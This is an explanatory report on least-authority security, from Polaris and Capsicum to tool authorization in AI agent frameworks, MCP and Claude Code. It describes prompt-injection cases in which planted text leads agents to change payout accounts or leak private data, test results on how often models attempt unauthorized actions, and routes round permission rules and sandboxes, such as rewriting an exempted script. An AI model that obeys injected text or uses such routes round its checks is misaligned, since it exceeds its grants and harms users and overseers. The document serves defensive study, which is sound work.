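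Under Polaris, a virus in a spreadsheet could still damage that spreadsheet, but the restricted account could not read the user's other documents or alter the startup folder. Twenty-five people at Hewlett-Packard, and some outside it, used the first test version from June 2005. One executive worked with it for several days before the team told him it was there. The developers reported that it had protected several users when viruses ran. The trial had no comparison group, so it is better evidence that people could work normally under Polaris than of how many attacks Polaris would stop.

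*Cool Tech At RSA*, a post on Adam Shostack's website, praised the simplicity of Polaris and pointed readers to a December 2004 discussion of attacks on its isolation. One serious gap was that Windows let any application send commands to any window on the desktop, so a confined program could make an unconfined one act for it. The 2006 test version closed this gap with a Windows feature, but the feature stopped users from pasting text until the team wrote a workaround.

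The 2006 version of Polaris did not restrict network access, so a virus could send the open document to a competitor. Many games and the encryption program PGP would not run under it. Users could always start an application in the normal way, which gave it all their authority. Hewlett-Packard had no plans at the time to make Polaris a product.

### Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. After a program calls `cap_enter`, the kernel refuses its requests that rely on system-wide names, such as file paths and process numbers. Neither the program nor any process it starts can lift this restriction. The program keeps its existing file descriptors, and other programs can pass it more.

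Ordinary file descriptors confer broad rights. Even a read-only descriptor lets a program change some of a file's metadata. Capsicum therefore lets a developer wrap a descriptor in a capability that permits only the operations the developer selects from about sixty. A capability made from an existing one can have the same rights or fewer. A capability for a directory covers the files beneath it, so a program holding one for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`.

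In the 2010 version, a program typically opened its files with all the user's authority and then gave that authority up, and choosing a file did not by itself grant access. Watson and colleagues left powerboxes and drag-and-drop to future research, but they had begun to explore an idea from Plash, a Unix command shell by Mark Seaborn. In Plash, typing a file name as an argument also grants the program access to that file. Under such a shell, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` would no longer need the authority to open every file the user can.

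Their conversion of tcpdump, a program that captures and displays network traffic, shows that the method can take little code but needs a lot of checking. The code that interprets packets had a history of vulnerabilities. The team added two lines to put the program into capability mode after it had opened its source of packets. An inspection then showed that it could still read the user's key presses through the terminal, so the team added a few lines to restrict its input and output. A trace showed that tcpdump could no longer look up domain names, because the standard library doesn't open a configuration file until the first lookup. The team fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service.

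The file compressor gzip took more work because the team had to move its compression routines into a separate process. This added 409 lines, about 16% of the program. The converted version at first ran faster than the original because of a bug. It did not pass the chosen compression level to the new process, which therefore used the wrong algorithm. After the bug was fixed, the converted version took 2.37 milliseconds longer per run than the original, and the two versions performed within 5% of each other on files of about 512 kilobytes.

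### Permissions wider than the job

The same paper compares the ways Google's Chromium browser confined the code that displays web pages. Chromium ran this code in a *sandbox*, a process with reduced rights, but each operating system offered different means of reducing those rights.

| System and mechanism | Lines of code | What the sandboxed code could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 | Possibly any internet server; files on many USB sticks |
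| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | The network and some shared memory |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Font directories; shared memory on an all-or-nothing basis |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 | Every file in `/etc`; the terminal |
| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 | Any file, for reading |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Resources that the browser handed over |

Watson and colleagues were comparing their own design with competing ones, and the count of 100 lines depends on Chromium's developers having already divided the browser into processes that exchange messages. The descriptions of what each sandbox left open are more informative than the line counts.

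SELinux, for example, can express fine-grained rules, but the policy for Chromium in Fedora Linux granted broad rights and placed all the sandboxes in one category, which risked letting them interfere with each other. Watson and colleagues attribute this to narrow policies being hard to write and maintain. Any change also required an administrator, so the browser could not create a new set of rules for each website.

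In two 2011 studies, Felt and colleagues examined excess authority in Android apps. One looked at apps that requested permissions they did not need. The other looked at apps that carried out protected operations for other apps that lacked the required permissions, an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Removing unused permissions would not fix this second problem, because the app carrying out the operations may need every permission it holds.

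Heat-ray, a 2009 research system, dealt with similar chains in company networks. An intruder who controls one computer can act as the people logged in there and use their rights to enter other computers, where different people are logged in. The intruder's authority comes from the combination of logins and access lists, even though each login may be legitimate and each access list may look reasonable by itself.

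### The dispute over revocation and confinement

Some researchers argued that capability systems had basic defects. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 doctoral thesis of their "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation was "infeasible" when capabilities were unforgeable references. *Capability Myths Demolished* replied to these claims.

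Miller and colleagues argue that the critics were describing a different kind of system, in which a capability resembles a door key. Anyone with a key can copy it and give the copy to anyone else, so nobody can confine it. A key also opens one particular lock, and the analogy includes no intermediary that could later refuse to open the door.

Object capabilities differ on both points. Alice cannot pass anything to Bob unless she has a reference to him, and because programs and resources are both objects, she can give him a Caretaker in place of Carol. Karger acknowledged in his thesis that KeyKOS, a working capability system, achieved confinement through factories like the one in the calculator example.

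Miller and colleagues concede in their reply that revocation makes Bob's reference useless but does not remove it. They also accept that Boebert's 1984 attack works wherever programs can pass capabilities by any route that carries data. They cite Shapiro and Weber (2000), who formally verified that systems that control capabilities and data separately, as the data diode does, can enforce confinement.

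The paper further argues that access lists make least privilege infeasible in practice. An access list has to name parties, and administrators find it hard to keep the names current when programs start and stop constantly. The lists therefore tend to name user accounts, which gives every program under an account the same rights.

Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told colleagues that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In a 2015 exchange on the Cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter called it a good piece of work but "a polemic". He complained that the authors let capability systems use clever constructions without considering that access-list systems might do the same. As he remembered it, the VMS operating system combined several lists when checking a request, including one attached to the running program. He also thought the authors had chosen examples that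 favoured capabilities. Bill Frantz, whom the authors thank for comments, replied that the paper did not extend the object-capability model, which had existed since the 1970s.

Polaris gives some support to Leichter's first objection, because it enforces a form of least authority using Windows accounts and access lists. Two of the people who wrote *Capability Myths Demolished* helped to build it. Access lists made least authority awkward on Windows. Polaris needs the copied files and the synchronizer, and its one account for each configured application is coarser than what an object-capability system would provide.

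The argument about confinement continues over capabilities that consist of data, such as the access tokens web services issue. In *Comparing capability systems* (March 2026), Karp and Miller discussed the view that such tokens lose confinement because a holder can copy them to anyone. Karp pointed out that certificates tied to a secret key have the same weakness, since the holder can also share the key. Miller replied that the access-control model and the medium that implements it are separate questions.

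### Why capability systems stayed rare

Miller and colleagues blame the slow adoption partly on these misunderstandings, which other researchers had cited as reasons to avoid capabilities. But people who knew and admired the systems also found practical obstacles. In *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, Langley (2005) judged several earlier systems excellent but thought their barrier to entry was too high.

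Existing software was one barrier, because programmers had written it on the assumption that it could open any file by name. That assumption was often hidden in a library, as with tcpdump's lookups. Programming languages pose a similar problem. An engineer on Google's Caja project, which built a capability-based subset of JavaScript, explains in *Google Caja* that removing ambient authority means removing *singletons*, shared objects that any code can reach without receiving a reference. Most languages have many of them. *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) lists as an advantage of Capsicum that developers can convert one program at a time while the rest of the system runs as before.

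Speed mattered more for the early designs, many of which kept the kernel very small and moved its other work into separate programs that exchanged messages. Commercial vendors largely chose faster, single-piece kernels instead. Capsicum avoided most of the slowdown by keeping ordinary system calls. Reading 10,000 bytes through a capability took 4.4% longer than through a plain descriptor.

Developers still had to divide programs into compartments themselves. The FreeBSD Foundation's *Cheri Building a Foundation for Secure Trusted Computing Bases* (2016) explains that this turns a program into a distributed system, with the complexity that involves. Developers therefore do it mainly where the division is trivial or where a flaw would be most dangerous, as in a web browser or a remote-login server. Watson and colleagues called programmability the "single largest problem" with Capsicum and similar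 approaches. Developers have to decide where to divide a program and cannot easily confirm that they chose well.

Least authority had a reputation for being hard to use because many earlier systems enforced narrow rights by interrupting the user. Some Java applications, for example, asked for permission in a dialog box whenever they needed a file. The box told users little about the consequences, and a user who silenced it for the rest of the session could no longer distinguish their own requests from the program's. CapDesk and Polaris showed that a desktop can avoid most of these prompts by treating the user's choice of a file as permission for the program to use it. This reduces the interruptions, but developers still have to convert their programs.

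Object capabilities have found some commercial use. Since 2024, programs on Cloudflare's Workers platform have called one another using a method listed in *awesome ocap*, a community reading list on object capabilities.

### Fixed programs and language models

Dividing an agent into separate parts should take less work than dividing a conventional program, and should slow it down less. A model already sends its tool calls as messages to a separate host program, so developers start with the hardest division in place. Starting a sandbox takes a few milliseconds, which is short compared with the time a model takes to produce a call.

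The powerbox is harder to apply to language-model agents. If a user attaches a spreadsheet to a request, the host can give the agent's tools access to that spreadsheet and nothing else. But if a user asks an agent to sort out the March invoices, the model chooses the files, perhaps after reading a message from a stranger. Polaris could treat a choice in its dialogue box as permission because a person had made it, but a file path in a model's output does not show that a person chose the file.

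Capsicum's usual sequence also suits fixed programs better than agents. tcpdump opens what it needs, gives up the rest of its authority and only then reads untrusted packets. An agent often discovers what it needs by reading, so a developer must either grant rights in advance for every task it might face or let it acquire more after it has read untrusted text. Tracing is less reliable for agents for a similar reason. A developer can trace which files tcpdump opens and expect much the same next time, but a trace of an agent's past work may omit something it needs today. Checking requested permissions against code, as is possible for an app, does not work for a model because no part of the model is a readable list of the calls it will make.

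The gaps in Polaris, however, did not depend on how Excel worked. A virus with access to a confidential document and an open network connection could leak the document, and so could an agent with the same two permissions. Commands also passed between windows, and an agent may similarly have routes that its list of tools omits.

The tools are mostly ordinary programs, so the older methods still apply to them. A file-reading tool that runs in capability mode and holds a descriptor for a single directory could open only the files beneath that directory, whatever path the model supplied.

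## Audits of what agent frameworks check before a tool runs

Confining a file-reading tool to one directory limits what any call to it can do, but some tools need broad rights for their ordinary work. A refund tool, for example, usually holds a payment key that works for every customer, so something has to check whether each refund is acceptable.

Whether anything checks a tool call before it runs depends largely on the *framework*, the ready-made code that passes a model's calls to the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked at whether the code checks that a call's specific argument values are allowed before the tool takes effect. He examined fixed versions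 of the code and did not test any live service.

### From the model's output to the tool

Suppose a shop's agent emits a call to `issue_refund` with an amount and a payment number. In LangChain, four things happen:

1. A parser turns the model's output into an object containing a tool name and an input.
2. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of the tools that the developer registered.
3. Code shared by all tools usually checks the shape of the input, for example that the amount is a number.
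4. The tool runs.

LangGraph looks up and invokes the tool in much the same way. Neither checks the values against a policy between steps 3 and 4. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that LangChain runs at set points, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the tool. They can also add a step that waits for a person's approval, but this is not the default.

LlamaIndex builds a similar table, checks that the requested tool's name is in it, and calls the tool with the values the model supplied. If the name is missing, the model gets a "not found" message and can try something else. LlamaIndex does not treat the attempt as a security event.

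The Stripe toolkit also lets the developer choose which actions the agent may use, and a restricted key limits which parts of the Stripe account those actions can reach. Within these limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and payment number the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote MCP service, but Mellafe Zuvic did not audit its internal checks.

### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

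All three frameworks control *tool exposure* by default, meaning the developer decides which tools the model may name. By default, none has *per-call authorization* that is deterministic and fails closed. A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same call and policy. A check that fails closed refuses the call if it finds no permission or hits an error.

Tool exposure determines whether an agent may issue refunds at all, and the developer usually decides this before the agent has read anything. Per-call authorization then determines whether the agent may refund a specific amount to a specific account at that moment. Checking that the input has the right format does not help with per-call authorization.

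Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a simulated shop and a fixed model output that requested changing the shop's payout account to one the shop did not own. LangChain made the change, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. Because he wrote the bad call himself, these tests show how the dispatchers handle such a call but not how often models produce one.

A separate test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when injected text presented it as part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and both groups included models with high rates. These are rates of attempts in a test environment, so they don't measure how many real deployments an attacker could exploit.

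### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. A call has to pass five stages:

1. The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. Each argument that the policy restricts, such as a destination account, must have a value on the operator's list.
3. The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
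4. Where the policy requires one, the request must have an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every earlier stage or that causes an error in the check.

The operator must write the policy somewhere the model cannot influence. If the model could add accounts to the approved list, the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list. For the same reason, a model must not draft the policy in advance, and the policy must stay fixed throughout a conversation.

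ScopeGate blocked the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempted bypasses, which included altered spellings, wrong data types, odd amounts and missing keys. This set had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which tested whether an amount was greater than the limit. NaN ("not a number") passed that test because any greater-than comparison with it is false. The current version requires the amount to lie within the permitted range.

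In a 40-round adaptive test, another model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed, and two were legitimate and went through. In a separate test of ten legitimate calls, ScopeGate allowed all ten.

One person wrote the check, the attacks and the scenarios, and the payments were simulated. The 48 bypasses are useful for catching known mistakes, but they are not a random sample of what an attacker might try. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses such calls. If it wrongly refused a quarter of them, it would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

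The design has gaps that these tests do not cover. Stage 2 restricts only the arguments that the operator thought to list. The ceiling in stage 3 applies to each call separately, so an agent could issue many refunds just below it, as long as each had a key. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

They also separate the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where the content that prompted the action came from, and a decision should draw on both. ScopeGate uses only the operator's grants, so it would allow a refund below the ceiling to an approved account even if the only reason for it was a stranger's email.

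### Leaving the check to the integrator

One defence of the frameworks is that per-call authorization is the job of the integrator, the developer who builds an application with them. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that this is their documented design, and he presents his findings as suggestions for hardening, not as vulnerabilities in any of the three frameworks.

The service that receives a tool call may have information that the framework cannot have, such as which accounts a shop has verified and how large a refund it allows. Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends that such services authorize every request themselves. Granados gives similar advice to anyone running a shared tool server. For example, if a request names a shopping cart, the server should check each time that the cart belongs to the caller.

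A check by the receiving service has the same weakness as Tymshare's operating system in Hardy's story. If the application sends every request under its own key, the service can verify the key but not which user the agent is acting for. Google's guidance therefore also recommends that the agent act with the individual user's permissions rather than through an application account with broader permissions.

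A framework can refuse calls that the developer has not provided for without knowing details such as a shop's accounts. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents with the code behind its coding agent, comes close to this. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.302, an SDK run with no permission mode set refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or function that approves it. In some other modes, however, Anthropic's documentation says the SDK can approve certain calls before the developer's function runs. The default is practical partly because the SDK comes with its own file and shell tools, so its designers could decide in advance which calls need approval, whereas LangChain's designers cannot know what a developer's custom tool will do.

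### MCP's authorization rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts its main controls on the connection between client and server. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, builds on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the application's request at an authorization server, which then issues the application an *access token*. The token carries *scopes*, which are named permissions such as `files:read`.

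Each token is for one MCP server. The client names that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the server needs to call another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the client's token and requires it to use a separate one from that service's authorization server. According to the protocol's security guidance, a service might accept a forwarded token as if the MCP server had already checked it, and the service's logs might attribute the request to the wrong party.

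These rules stop one service's token from working at another, but they do not require the second token to be weaker than the first. A client with only `files:read` could be connected to a server whose own token also allows deleting files. The client has no permission to delete files, but whether it has the authority to do so depends on the server's code.

The specification allows a server to decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments, but does not require it to. For example, writing to a payroll folder could require a different scope from writing to a scratch folder. The security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes alone, with no authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake.

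During a long task, a client's scopes tend to accumulate. When a call needs a scope the client lacks, the server rejects the call and identifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token covering both its old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps access it may need later. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope once the agent has finished the job that needed it. An agent that writes one file at the start of a task may still be able to write files hours later, after reading a stranger's email. The specification recommends short-lived tokens, but a client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it obtain new ones.

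The initial set of scopes can also be broad. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes, but if the server's first response doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope the server advertises.

Authorization in MCP is optional, and these rules apply to servers reached over the web. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision, has the same rule. Taking credentials from the environment is ambient authority, in the sense used earlier, because the server can use any credentials it finds there. The security guidance recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox and warn users that these servers otherwise have the client's privileges.

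MCP tools can also have labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the project's maintainers, stresses that these are only hints, since a dishonest server could label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. The post recommends network controls or sandboxes where a developer needs a guarantee.

The maintainers also argue that a tool's danger depends on what else is in the session. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email provides the first two, and another company's server may provide the third. Users routinely combine servers, and a label on one tool cannot describe the combination. Tabata (2026) similarly points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that trust relationships in one deployment may span several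 organizations.

### Rules and modes in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. If the developer denies a tool by name, Claude Code removes it from the list of tools given to the model. If the developer denies a pattern, such as shell commands beginning with `rm`, the tool stays on the list and Claude Code checks each call against the pattern.

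Claude Code applies "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so a narrow permission cannot override a broad prohibition. Anthropic emphasizes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt may therefore change what the model attempts without changing what the program permits.

The *permission mode* determines how Claude Code handles most calls that no rule settles. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on one plan. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Another mode refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly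 all checks and is meant for isolated machines.

When Claude Code itself queries the classifier, it sends the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the results of those calls, so text on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to production or sending sensitive data to outside services. If the classifier returns no decision, the action does not run.

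Auto mode is a per-call check that takes argument values into account and usually fails closed, but it is not deterministic. It also relies on the conversation as a record of what the user wants. If a user tells the agent not to push code, the classifier will apply that limit, but the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic states that auto mode does not guarantee safety and recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

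In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on the tool. If a user tells it not to ask again about file edits, the approval lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the approval and applies it to later sessions in the same repository. The command can then run in later tasks without a new approval, regardless of what the agent has read since.

Claude Code can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the assignment, each of the subagent's actions and its final report. The same allow and block rules apply to the subagent's actions as to its parent's, so delegation adds review but doesn't automatically reduce authority.

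*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes an agent runtime that narrows a child agent's authority by giving it a copy of the parent's permission check and a shorter list of tools. In Yu's small test of his own system, these protections blocked an unauthorized action and hid all five tools that might have let the child escape its limits. With both protections removed, the action went through and the tools were visible.

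### Limits on the running command

A permission rule applies before a command runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the command can do while running. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to confine shell commands and any processes they start. By default, they can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They also need approval to connect to a new internet domain.

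In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. Approval gives only that command access to those hosts. This is close to Miller's preference for granting rights with each request.

According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default, and it does not cover the agent's file tools or local MCP servers. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. A rule that allows the command also allows the retry, so a developer who allows `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, may have allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

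The sandbox can also protect passwords and keys, but someone has to list the files and environment variables that contain them. Anthropic's cloud sessions instead keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine in which each session runs. A proxy holds the token and issues credentials with limited scope for use inside the machine, much as the Caretaker keeps a broad right and passes on a weaker one. Another proxy restricts which internet sites the session can reach. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access may still leak data it can read.

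The table compares these systems. A dash means that the audit or documentation cited here does not cover the question.

| System and version | What it grants | Are argument values checked? | Are ambient credentials in reach? | Does delegation narrow authority? | When does a grant end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain `00ad96c`, LangGraph `bdb323e` | Named tools | Shape only, by default | Tools can use the application's credentials | — | — |
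| LlamaIndex 0.14.23 | Named tools | No value authorization by default | Tools can use the application's credentials | — | — |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit `0b4961f`, `f54c9e6` | Chosen actions, within a restricted key's scope | Not against a policy | The toolkit uses the restricted key | — | — |
| MCP authorization, 28 July 2026 | A token for one server, with scopes | If the server chooses to | Yes, for local servers | Separate token for the next service, not necessarily weaker | When the token expires, though the client may renew it |
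| Claude Code rules and modes, up to 2.1.302 | Tools, command patterns, file paths, web domains | Yes, by pattern, user or classifier | Yes, for unsandboxed commands | Not automatically in auto mode | With the session for file edits; saved shell approvals persist |
| Claude Code shell sandbox, up to 2.1.285 | Writable directories and network domains | No; it limits effects instead | Users can block the ones they list | Child processes keep the same limits | After one command for hosts approved in auto mode |
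| Claude Code cloud sessions, 2026 | Repository access and listed internet sites | — | The main GitHub token stays outside | Yes, for repository credentials | — |

The three audited frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit, check the least. This is easier to explain for the first two, which must work with any tool a developer writes, than for the Stripe toolkit, which handles only Stripe operations. MCP strictly limits which server may accept a token but leaves most decisions about values to that server. Claude Code has the most detailed checks, and much of that detail exists because one of its tools is a shell.

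### One entry for a shell

An agent with few tools can still have broad authority if one of them is a shell. A shell can start any program on the machine that its account may run, and those programs can read files, use stored credentials and contact other computers. A code interpreter is similar because the caller supplies the program.

Per-call authorization is much harder for shell commands. To check a refund, ScopeGate compares an account with a list and an amount with a ceiling. But a shell command is a small program, and no algorithm can determine in general what an arbitrary program will do. Claude Code splits compound commands and checks each part, and it asks the user about any command that it cannot parse or that exceeds 10,000 characters. But Anthropic warns that rules match the text of a command, so a rule that prohibits a program may miss the same program invoked in another form.

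A shell can also bypass the limits on other tools. If a developer restricts Claude Code's web tool to one site but lets the agent run shell commands freely, the agent can still contact any site through the shell. A rule against reading a certain file stops the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but a Python script can still open the file. Only a boundary around the running process, such as the sandbox, blocks all these routes.

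The MCP maintainers reach a similar conclusion from a demonstration in which an agent could read a calendar and run code. Text in a calendar event was enough to cause the theft of private data. They consider the code tool crucial and argue that it would have been just as dangerous built into the application as supplied through MCP. Google's guidance recommends single-purpose tools instead of an open-ended one that can execute any command.

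That advice is hard to follow for a coding agent, which has to build and test software its designers have never seen. Developers can approve particular commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and Claude Code's auto mode suspends broader permissions, such as one covering every Python program. But even a narrow rule may cover a command that runs files the agent can edit. Anthropic warns that if a developer exempts a command from the sandbox and that command runs a script in the working directory, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with all the user's access, using a command that still matches the rule.

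## Measurements of what an approved command goes on to do

A coding agent that asks for permission to run a command usually shows the developer only the command's text. The command may start other programs that the text does not mention. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of such approvals with what the approved commands went on to do.

### An approved installation

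The main example comes from Vite, an open-source tool for building websites. An agent working on a copy of Vite's code asked for approval to install the packages the project depends on, using a program called pnpm. The approval record contained the exact command and listed one kind of effect, running a process. After the approval, pnpm also ran a `postinstall` script, which a project can define to run as part of an installation, and the installation wrote a file to the project's folder. The record did not list any file changes, although nobody had tampered with the project.

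The approval gave the agent permission to run one command, but the agent's authority included whatever the project's scripts did. An attacker who controls one of those scripts can therefore act through the approved command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with a malicious dependency whose build script reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and changes the user's shell settings. The approval prompt would show only an ordinary build command.

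Zhang and colleagues call the omission "approval laundering", whether or not anyone intended it.

### When a record covers a workflow

Under their definition, an approval covers a workflow only if every class of effect that the workflow could have appears in the record:

Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(*p*), for every τ in C(*a*, *m*, *s*₀)

Here *a* is the approved command, *m* is the scripts and configuration files it uses, and *s*₀ is the state of the machine before it runs. C is the set of runs that could follow, each lasting until the work stops or needs approval again. Rep(*p*) contains the classes of effect listed in the record *p*, and Eff(τ) contains those that occur in the run τ.

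The record therefore has to be an upper bound on the command's effects, like the bounds on authority in Miller and Shapiro's work. A single run with an unlisted effect proves that the record is incomplete, but other runs could have unlisted effects even if one run has none. A record that listed every class of effect would always satisfy the definition, so Zhang and colleagues also measure how many of the listed effects occur.

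If two runs have identical records but call for different decisions, no rule that reads only the record can be certain of deciding both correctly. Suppose a policy allows a package installation that only runs processes, but requires a second approval if the installation also changes files. If the record contains only the command, the rule receives the same input in both cases and must treat them alike. Choosing at random does not help, because the probabilities of the two decisions cannot both be 1.

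The proof is short and the result is nearly obvious, but it shows that more general knowledge about package installations would not improve the rule enough. The rule must also use information about the particular project, such as the contents of its scripts. Without that information, the only options are to assume the worst, refuse the command, ask for approval again or confine the command.

### Omitted effects in 111 approvals

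The experiments used six classes of effect: running a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container (an isolated environment for running software) and using an MCP tool. Zhang and colleagues collected 111 pairs, each with the information captured for an approval and a trace of what happened when the command ran. The pairs covered nine kinds of workflow, including package installations, software builds and MCP calls.

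They then counted the pairs in which the available information left out at least one observed effect. With only the explicit fields of the approval, 40 pairs had an omission. Adding general knowledge of the command, such as the fact that installers write files, reduced the number to 17. Adding what a program could work out from the project's scripts and configuration files before the run reduced it to 13.

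| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Omissions, explicit fields only | With general knowledge of the command | With configuration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test workflows under known conditions | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared tests run in five coding agents | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public software projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

The overall proportion, 36%, depends on how many pairs came from each source, so it does not estimate how often everyday approvals omit something. The 40 shared tests were a control to check that the way each agent captured approvals did not create omissions. The count of zero omissions in these tests depends on a strict coding rule that does not treat merely reading an environment setting as an effect.

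The 11 runs from public projects are more realistic, and in ten of them the listed effects omitted something. In eight of those ten, an installation or build command had changed files, which most developers would expect. These eight cases are therefore better evidence that the records were incomplete than that developers would be surprised. The omissions still matter if an automated rule, or an auditor months later, relies on the listed effects.

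The other two omissions came from calls to a documentation tool through MCP. The record listed the calls' use of an MCP tool but not their use of the network. Knowing that a call uses MCP is not enough to tell whether it uses the network, because some MCP servers run on the user's own machine. However, a 123-byte configuration file, available before the call, showed that this server was remote.

### Predicting effects before the decision

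Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a program could supply the missing information before the decision. Their program reads a project's scripts and configuration files and predicts which classes of effect will occur. They fixed the program and its predictions before running one workflow from each of 18 projects they had not used before. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17.

On average, the program predicted 92.6% of the effects that occurred in a workflow (recall), and 94.1% of the effects it predicted did occur (precision). Using only general knowledge of the command gave the same precision but a lower recall of 77.0%. Adding the predictions to the records cut the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. All three were changes to files that the Node.js runtime writes to its cache.

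The sample had only seventeen workflows, with at most two of each kind, so the averages could be quite different on a larger set. The researchers have not released the raw data, which makes the results hard to check.

The coarse classes are a more serious limitation, because a record can satisfy the definition and still omit the fact that should decide whether to approve a command. Downloading a package and uploading a password both count as "network", and the classes do not distinguish a scratch file from a login script. In the test on the 17 workflows, a file effect generally required a file to change. A script that read a private key and sent it to a stranger would therefore count only as running a process and using the network, as many harmless installations do.

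The predictions would also lead to more prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried a policy that requested an extra approval whenever the program found an added effect, a further script or a warning. It did so in 17 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine chosen as low-risk or negative controls. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, the policy requested an extra approval even though the run had no class of effect beyond those already listed from general knowledge of the command. The researchers acknowledge that asking too often could tire approvers, and they did not test whether the longer record helps anyone make better decisions.

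Zhong and colleagues avoid having to predict a command's effects by using a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The user can review what the command actually did to the files before deciding. This works for overwritten or deleted files, but it cannot recall a key that a script has already sent elsewhere.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

A fuller record is useful only if someone reads it. The most widely quoted figure on this point comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The post describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but gives no sample size, period or method for the figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%, again without describing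 the sample. The increase does not show that users became less careful, because the users and the commands that triggered prompts may have changed.

Even an accurate approval rate is weak evidence of how attentive a user is. If 3% of prompts were for commands that a user should refuse, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of all prompts, but so would a user who read nothing and refused 3% at random. Telling these users apart requires knowing which prompts deserved refusal.

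Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that users click reflexively, and points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it presents. But users who read every prompt might well also reject plans more often than commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command and rejecting one is a natural way to ask for changes.

### A planted command

The August post also reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.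 The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

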